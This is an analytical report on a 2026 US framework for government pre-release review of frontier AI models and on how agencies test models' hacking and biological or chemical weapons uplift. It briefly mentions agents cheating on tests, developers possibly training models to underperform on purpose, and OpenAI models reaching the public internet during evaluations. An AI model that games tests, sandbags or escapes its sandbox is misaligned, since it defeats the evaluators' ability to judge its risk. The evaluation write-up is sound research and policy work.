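A review before release would be especially useful for an open-weight model. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters after launch, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. CNN reported that experts think open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, an ability that triggers a review of a closed model could appear soon afterwards in an open model that the government does not have to see before release.

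Excluding open-weight models also has reasons behind it. Many of the most popular ones are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to submit them to the NSA. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies join because they want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A rule for open models might therefore apply mostly to American developers. Open models also help defenders, since a bank can adapt one to protect its own systems without sending data to an outside company.

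According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The Center can still test these models, as it has tested DeepSeek's, but only after they are released, unless the developer offers earlier access.

### The gaps, and the case for keeping it voluntary

In July 2026, before the framework existed, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on the term "covered frontier model" without defining it. The August framework apparently defines it, but with two vague terms and a classified threshold. A developer not included in the briefings cannot tell from public documents whether its next model would be covered.

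The order also brings no new money. The clearinghouse for software flaws is unfunded, and the Congressional Research Service asked what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as the benchmark, and which organisation should do it. The benchmark will need constant upkeep because models quickly become too capable for old tests. The order tells officials to "maintain" it and expands a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

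The design of the review leaves three further gaps. A large developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The third is the hardest to judge from outside. Thirty days is enough to run a large set of automated tests, but it may be too short for skilled hackers to learn what a new model can do when they combine it with their own tools. The government may also get fewer than 30 days.

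The Congressional Research Service also raised the risk that agencies collecting details of unreleased models and unrepaired software flaws would become a more attractive target for spies and criminals. This risk would grow with the programme's success. Companies may face probing questions about how they built their models and what their own red-teaming found.

Some supporters of the order wanted it to go further. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed it but called for mandatory reporting and monitoring. He and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would make the Energy Department run compulsory reviews of advanced AI systems. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also asked Congress to make the protections mandatory, Roll Call reported.

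A voluntary review has advantages, however. Trump could start it at once, while a compulsory one would probably have needed a new statute. Testers also depend on the developer's goodwill for help that is hard to specify in a law, such as a version of the model without safeguards or an engineer who can explain why a test failed. A company that expects a penalty might supply only the minimum and send lawyers to the meetings.

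Trump feared that a heavier process would slow American companies down and make them lose their lead over China. A compulsory 90-day review would have delayed every important launch. Delay is a weaker objection to a short review of the few models with the strongest hacking abilities, since companies already spend time testing these before release.

On balance, a voluntary review was a reasonable way to begin, as long as the largest developers kept taking part. Its main weakness is that a company with something to hide can decline to submit its model.

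### NSPM-11: the government as a customer

The order is mainly about hackers using powerful AI models against American systems. NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days later, mostly concerns the government's own use of such models. It directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service.

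Whether a model works reliably for an agency is a separate question from whether a criminal could misuse it. An excellent ability to find software flaws might make a model suitable for the NSA and also raise concern under the June 2026 order.

The two documents overlap on security. NSPM-11 has the NSA, the secretaries of defence and energy, and the Director of National Intelligence help companies protect their models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, summarised the aim as deeper partnerships with AI companies and protection from foreign adversaries.

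The NSA therefore deals with the same companies in several roles. Its director decides which models are covered, its AI Security Center helps developers guard against theft, and the agency may want to use the models itself. These roles give its staff an unusually good view of the technology, but they also create a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants early use of a model may be reluctant to recommend that the company hold it back.

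### When the government had Anthropic suspend access

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence to export either of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, "to any destination worldwide" or to share them with any foreign person (Bloomberg, 2026). Mythos 5 was a cybersecurity system, and Fable 5 was a less capable version that Anthropic had built on it for the general public.

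The legal basis was export control law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed letter". The department uses such a letter to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular items, without first writing a general rule. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend these controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

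The letter did not mention American customers, but they lost access to the models as well. Under export control law, giving controlled technology to a foreign person can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Presumably it could not reliably check every user's nationality. Another law firm note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers to consider whether they needed such checks.

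Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and cut off access that night. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a method of bypassing, apparently, the models' safeguards. Officials may have had good reasons they could not put in writing, but outsiders cannot check.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic met officials to discuss the security problems, and the department gave some trusted partners access to the models again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up with the wrong people. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5,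 clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter.

### How voluntary is the review?

The suspension did not break the order's ban on mandatory licensing, because Commerce used export controls, which rest on a different law. But Anthropic could not offer two finished products until officials were satisfied, which is close to what a licensing system would do. The ban gives companies little protection as long as the government can use export controls to reach the same result.

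No public evidence shows that the government has punished a company for refusing to submit a model. The action against Anthropic came before the framework existed and, as far as the company could tell, followed a specific security concern. Anthropic received the letter even though it had a testing agreement with the Center, which had apparently tested one of the two models only days before.

Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The institute argued that this could amount to jawboning, in which officials threaten penalties to get an agreement that the law does not require. It also warned that a future administration could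 use the same power against a company whose models it considered politically biased.

Michael's threat probably makes the largest developers more likely to take part, since a shutdown of even three weeks is expensive. It could also make them more guarded, because reporting a dangerous ability early gives officials grounds for restricting the model as well as time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply. An assurance that officials would not base export controls on what a company volunteers would help, but no published document contains one.

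## How do agencies test a model's hacking ability, and what have they found?

Whether a model counts as a covered frontier model depends on its score on a classified hacking test. The Center and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have published tests that show how evaluators arrive at such scores and how the scores can be wrong. These tests range from written questions to attacks on imitation company networks. The more realistic tests cost more, so evaluators can repeat them only a few times.

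### Question sets

The simplest test is a list of questions, for example about how a common type of software flaw works. The model usually answers without tools, and its score is the share it gets right. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a joint test from November 2024 by US AISI (the Center's name at the time) and UK AISI, another model marked most of the answers to such questions, and a person who knew the solutions checked them. The hacking results the two institutes published came from practical tasks instead.

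Even the layout of a question can change a score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that this Chinese model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt its developer had supplied. A larger problem is that a model may know about hacking without being able to do it. For example, it might explain a type of flaw perfectly but fail to notice one in a program.

### Capture-the-flag exercises

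In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a "flag", usually a random string of characters. Evaluators can mark the exercise automatically by checking the string the model submits. The exercises come from competitions for human hackers, which gives evaluators a rough idea of how hard each one is.

The clearest public account of the method is the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on o1, which they tested before OpenAI released it in December 2024. The Center used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had collected from four professional-level competitions. Its software sent o1 the task, ran each command the model wrote, and returned the result so that the model could choose its next step. The model worked on an isolated computer with a command line, Python, standard security tools and a program for taking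 software apart. It had ten attempts at each challenge, and an attempt failed if the model had not submitted the flag after 100 messages.

The Center scored the results by Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@10, the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. For o1 these were 34.5% and 45%. Pass@10 is a better guide to what an attacker could do if they can retry without consequences, while Pass@1 is better if one failed attempt would alert the victim.

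The best comparison models had a Pass@10 of 35%, ten points below o1's. All the models faced the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any of the others solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It was therefore better on this set, though perhaps only because of its cryptography. The ten-point lead looks weak on its own because the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary with a different selection of challenges, was about eight points for each model. None of the five models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

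AISI ran its own set of 47 challenges, 32 of them unpublished, and o1 did slightly worse than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On tasks suited to a technical person with little security knowledge, o1 solved 79% and Claude 90%. On "apprentice" tasks, which call for one to three years of professional experience, o1 solved 36% and Claude 46%. AISI considered these differences to be within the margin of error. The report's opening summary lists o1's apprentice score as 46%, but its detailed results and the shorter US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%.

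Some of these scores may reflect the testing more than the models' abilities. The early version of o1 had trouble using the tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their instructions, added ways to recover from errors and reran all the tests. They warned that a version better suited to the tools might do better. AISI tried only one design for the software around the model and said it could not establish the upper limit of o1's abilities. Both institutes also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it.

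Claude's results illustrate the problem. In November 2024 the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of AISI's apprentice tasks, compared with 29% for the best of the other models. A month later it scored 46%. The institutes do not explain the rise in their summaries. The model was nominally the same, so the rise probably came from differences in the number of attempts or in the testers' software.

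Models have since become too capable for the 2024 exercises. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts a year later. The Center now uses its own harder set, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University.

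### Known flaws in real software

Testing models on flaws found in real software is more realistic than using competition challenges, which are designed to have a solution. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

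Models get credit for partial success. Sixteen flags mark progress from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code, and a model's score is the share of all available flags it captures. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, the Center allowed each model 300 messages per flaw. The scores below are percentages, with standard errors.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
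| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits. GPT-5.5 scored higher on capture-the-flag challenges, but the difference was small enough to be chance. If an agency based its threshold on only one of these tests, the choice of test could determine which models crossed it.

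A low score on these tests can reflect a refusal rather than a lack of ability. The American companies switched off their external filters for the tests, but CAISI did not test any version of a model with its trained refusals removed.

ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it does not measure whether the model could have found it. Mythos's ability to find unknown flaws caused much concern, and this ability is much harder to score because evaluators have no list of right answers, a specialist has to confirm each reported flaw, and nobody can count the flaws the model missed. The Center's published cyber benchmarks do not appear to include a test of this ability.

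### Simulated networks

The most realistic published tests use a cyber range, an imitation of an organisation's computer network. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The evaluators record how many steps a model completes and whether it finishes.

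The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs.

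Results in these tests depend heavily on how many tokens a model can use (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit. A model that stops at step 22 may simply have run out of tokens. Failures can also be misleading. The first version of Mythos never finished Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

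High scores also need careful interpretation, because the ranges had no security staff trying to stop the intruder and lacked common defensive tools. Models started with access to the network and were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It plans to add monitoring and active defences to future ranges.

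More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. In range tests of some OpenAI models, AISI had the company's cyber filters switched off and deliberately gave the models internet access so they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. OpenAI later listed these tests among several incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during outside evaluations.

AISI also uses its shorter tasks to track how quickly models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI was unsure whether this was the start of a faster trend, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert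 eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so these tasks are now too easy to show which of the best models is more capable.

### Comparing Chinese and American models

Since 2025 the Center has mostly published evaluations of open-weight models from China. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, 2025). When the Center used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

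The scores support a narrower claim than that of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates". *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) repeated the cyber results and added a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CVE-Bench, the other test in the table, is named after the public catalogue of known software flaws. All scores are percentages of tasks solved.

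| Model | Country | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | Closed | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | Closed | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | US | Open | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Open | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | Open | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | Open | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Open | 16.7 | 26.7 |

The best closed American models were far ahead of DeepSeek V3.1, but the American open-weight model, gpt-oss, had only a modest lead over it. Kimi then beat gpt-oss on one test and lost on the other. Much of the apparent gap between American and Chinese models therefore comes from comparing closed models with open-weight ones.

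The Center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 went further and put the gap in months. CAISI's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimates that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, the Center combined results from several subjects using item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students and questions. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is

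1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The Center finds the values that best fit the scores of 35 models, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving. The Center found that DeepSeek's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, an American model that had come out about eight months earlier.

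DeepSeek's own results put its model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the Center's three mathematics tests, but fell behind on abstract puzzles, rewriting software in another programming language and hacking. The Center chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the tests were not public, which guards against memorised answers but also prevents DeepSeek from checking those scores. The estimate of eight months also depends on the Center's decision to give five subjects equal weight.

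The eight-month estimate is also least reliable for hacking. DeepSeek attempted only some of the 285 capture-the-flag challenges, and the Center used the statistical model to estimate that it would score 32% on the full set. Hacking makes up only a fifth of the overall result, so the estimate does not measure how long it will take an open-weight model to hack as well as today's best closed one.

The Center assessed the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, separately from its overall ability. It found the model about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old, while its overall ability matched that of a six-month-old model. In this case at least, the gap was smaller in hacking than in general. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits. This is the Center's latest published evaluation, because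 it has since stopped releasing its reports.

These evaluations don't all favour American companies. In 2025 the Center found that one American model cost 35% less to use than a comparable DeepSeek model. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. This suggests that the staff reported what they measured, even if Lutnick drew a very broad conclusion from their results.

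### Ten runs and a threshold

An agency needs more than a ranking to decide whether a model is dangerous enough for a review. It might, for example, review any model that finishes AISI's 32-step range in at least half of all attempts. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10, but ten runs are too few to tell whether either version's true success rate is above or below half.

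The ten runs are a small sample of all the runs that the testers could have made. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that would fit the sample reasonably well. Wilson's formula works well for small samples. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

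This gives an interval of about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. Both intervals include 50%, so neither version's true success rate is clearly above or below 50%.

The intervals also overlap, though overlap alone doesn't settle whether the later version is better. If the versions were equally good, a difference of at least this size would appear by chance about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The later version is probably better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, but the results on the first range are not enough to show it.

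If an agency ignored the intervals and passed any model that succeeded in at least 5 of 10 runs, it would often be wrong. A model with a true success rate of 60% would fail about one time in six, and a model with a true rate of 30% would pass about one time in seven.

If the success rates stayed the same over 100 runs, the intervals would shrink to about 22–40% and 50–69%, just enough to put the two versions on opposite sides of the line. But at up to 100 million tokens per run, this could take 10 billion tokens for one model on one range, and it would show only how the model does on that network. NIST has published a paper arguing that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. This would at least make clear whether an error margin covers only new runs of the same task or new tasks as well.

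The choice of threshold matters as much as the number of runs. A 50% success rate is a strange threshold for an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, provided that nobody notices the failures. If the threshold were finishing the range even once, both versions of Mythos would clearly have met it. Even then, ten failures would not prove that a model was safe, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time.

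For these reasons, an agency would do better to set a fairly low threshold for review and treat a doubtful result as meeting it. It would review some models unnecessarily, but a review lasts 30 days at most, and missing a dangerous model could do far more harm.

### What a final score leaves out

Most of these tests score only what a model achieves and ignore the steps it took. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, and has co-written a new paper on evaluating AI agents, described the problem in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight, for example, can miss a serious mistake made along the way. You cannot tell that it happened, he said, "unless you're looking at the entire set of steps".

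The score in a hacking test can overstate or understate an agent's ability. An agent might get the flag through a mistake in the test's set-up that no real target would have, and score as well as one that broke in properly. Agents do sometimes cheat, and NIST lists a post about this on the Center's research blog. Another agent might carry out nearly all of a difficult attack but get no credit because it submitted the flag in the wrong format. An agent could also take over the whole network while setting off every alarm, which AISI's ranges don't penalise.

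The remedy is to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. Hacking specialists from the Center, the NSA and CISA read them for the o1 test and gave their views on how realistic the challenges were and what the model could contribute to a real attack. But a transcript can run to hundreds of messages, and an evaluation may produce hundreds of transcripts. The o1 test produced 400, from ten attempts at each of 40 challenges. Automatic checks can pick out suspicious transcripts, but someone who knows how to hack still has to judge them.

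### What classified tests can add

The published tests are weakest at covering the skills of the most capable attackers. AISI rates its tasks on a scale from complete beginner to "well-resourced nation state". In 2024 only two of its tasks were at expert level and none was above it. US AISI and UK AISI explained that it is hard to build automated tests at the level of state hackers, who have great skill and large resources. The NSA employs people who work at that level. It could base tasks on methods that foreign governments use, or on flaws that are still secret. It could also build ranges that resemble well-defended military or industrial networks.

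There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since attackers could learn from a published task and developers could train their models to do well on it or to do badly on purpose. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy described the NSA's classified benchmark as a notable shift away from public discussion of AI safety.

But secrecy also stops outsiders from catching mistakes. Readers can spot the conflicting figures for o1 only because the two institutes published their results in detail. If the NSA's testers gave a model too few attempts, or used software that it could not operate properly, nobody outside the government would know. The Federation of American Scientists also objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It suggested using research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department, such as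 MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff and take no money from AI developers, though a second assessment would lengthen a short review.

The NSA could also make its results easier to judge without revealing the tasks. It could publish how many attempts each model gets, how large the budgets are, whether the models still have their trained refusals, and how it treats a score whose error margin crosses the threshold.

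## How do agencies test for help with biological and chemical weapons, and what have they found?

Agencies, companies and researchers test for help with biological weapons indirectly. They measure things related to the danger, such as how well a model answers questions about viruses, or whether beginners do better in a laboratory with its help. They can't try out a biological weapon the way they can run a software exploit written by a model on an isolated computer to see whether it works. Models outscore experts on written tests, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners. Most of the detailed public results come from companies and outside researchers, not from federal agencies.

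### Why biology is harder to test than hacking

Instructions for growing a virus can look right to an expert and still fail, perhaps because a dish is contaminated or an ingredient is wrong. To check whether they work, someone has to follow them in a laboratory, which can take weeks. Each repeat of the test needs new people, because anyone who has already tried the task has learned from it, whereas evaluators can rerun a hacking test for the price of the computing.

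Evaluators cannot use even this slow method for the most dangerous tasks. Making a pathogen to check a model's answer would risk an accident, and other countries might take the experiment for a weapons programme, with no way to verify that it wasn't one. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has no inspectors or verification mechanism.

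Secrecy also makes these tests harder to write. A university biologist without access to classified knowledge may focus the questions on a step that was never the real obstacle, and an official who knows the real obstacle can't put it in a public test.

Evaluators also have to decide which users they are worried about. At a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on, some participants stressed that general-purpose models spread useful knowledge to more people, including malicious ones. Others were more concerned that specialised biological tools may let skilled scientists do things nobody could do before. Tests with beginners provide little evidence about this second danger.

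### Written questions

The cheapest substitute is an exam. Specialists write questions, for example about why an experiment has failed, and evaluators compare the model's answers with agreed ones. The evaluators can cover the practical problems of laboratory work without asking for a weapon, and can repeat the exam for each new model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting.

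Scores this high make the exams less useful. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the problem using item response theory, the method the Center used for its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. An average score can hide these gains because scores on the easy questions barely change from one model to the next.

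A low benchmark score is easier to interpret than a high one. If a model fails basic questions with its safeguards off and a fair chance to answer, it probably can't help anyone much. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge. Benchmark questions use experts' vocabulary, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

Researchers can partly test how much a model helps people by giving them an exam. In a 2026 experiment that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe, novices answered questions on virology and molecular biology, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Those with a model were 4.16 times more accurate. Beginners can evidently get a good deal of knowledge from a model, at least when someone else has written the questions. The participants worked only at computers, so the experiment couldn't show whether they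 could have done any of the laboratory work.

### DualChem

In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry exam and the first benchmark from its partnership with the Center. The two had announced a joint research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

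DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The questions could come from a chemist doing ordinary work or from a criminal, whereas older benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale keeps the questions private.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. Their average accuracy was about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. The models' judgements of how serious a question was also differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it answered "in most scenarios", though FedScoop gives no percentage.

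Answering isn't necessarily a mistake, because most people who ask such questions presumably have good reasons. More worryingly, the models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, although Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. A score of 67% would be more informative alongside the score of a working chemist, or of a beginner with a textbook. Sehwag presented the project as a way to study how much a novice gains from a model, but asking models questions can't measure that without a comparison group of people.

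All of these figures come from Scale, which was describing its own product. The company builds tests for governments and businesses, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that it could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. Scale therefore has a reason to present DualChem as a success, though not an obvious reason to exaggerate the models' faults. The results would be more convincing if the Center published results of its own.

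### Harmless stand-ins

Testers can also have people do a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. In the simplest version, participants only write a plan. In a study that RAND published in 2024, teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model, and experts compared the plans. RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two sets of plans. The models dated from late 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

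Laboratory tests with harmless stand-ins provide better evidence than written tests, because a plan that looks convincing on paper may fail with actual cells. Researchers can choose materials that require many of the same skills as dangerous ones, but someone has to judge how closely the test resembles the real task. A person who succeeds with a harmless virus hasn't had to obtain a dangerous one, work with it safely or turn it into a weapon.

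Few researchers have run such trials, and most of the trials have been very small. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a 2025 laboratory study whose results were "consistent with skills-based uplift", but it had only ten participants, five in each group, so one unusually gifted beginner could change the result.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The trial by Hong and colleagues, most of them from the research group Active Site, was much larger. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before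 learning their group.

The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

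The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

Too few participants succeeded for the trial to measure the effect precisely. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. The result is compatible with models hindering beginners, making no difference or more than doubling their chances of success.

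The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from about 7% to about 12%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than one fixed in advance. The most useful result is the upper limit, which makes a very large average benefit from those models unlikely.

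Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Even so, people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because beginners learn more from watching someone handle cells than from reading about it. Those with AI also became less convinced that it was useful as the weeks passed.

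### What the trial leaves open for 2026 models

Most of the models in the trial were released by mid-2025. GPT-5 became available only in the second half of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 just days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were also not expert AI users. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although the work included judging the health of cells by eye.

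The models' errors in the participants' chat logs are a more specific reason to doubt that the result still holds. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about how to assemble DNA, proposing incorrect sequences and materials. A better model can correct these errors of information without anyone becoming more skilful. The researchers note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer mistakes in analysing sequences.

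The trial's design could also have made the tasks easier than a real project. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up, and did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through all of them. A model might help with the steps the trial left out, or beginners might fail at those steps whatever model they use.

The study's industry funder, the Frontier Model Forum, and its charitable funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board. The Forum's members include AI developers with an interest in a reassuring result. But the funders had no control over the design, and the researchers registered the main measure before the participants started. Both facts limit how far anyone could have shaped the outcome.

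Developers' own assessments have become more worrying since then. In June 2026 Anthropic published its tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the models that the Commerce Department restricted later that month. According to a summary by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the company classified the models as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, existing types of chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. It judged that the models fell short of its next threshold, which covers novel weapons, but said this judgment was "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

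In one of Anthropic's exercises, pairs of biologists without specialist knowledge used the models to design protocols for beneficial research. Expert graders rated their work as comparable to that of specialist teams or better. On one task, a pair took about 16 hours to do work that graders estimated could have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The longer time was not measured in a comparison group, and the exercise ended with a written design. The result suggests that the models greatly help trained biologists with planning. Half the participants in the Hong trial came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of practice in the main laboratory techniques.

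People with some training may matter more than complete beginners. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that the Belfer report cites, expected groups with some scientific background but no frontier expertise to gain the most in the near term. A trial with trained biologists would be a better test of that prediction, though researchers would have to be more careful about what they taught participants.

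### The nuclear agency and Anthropic

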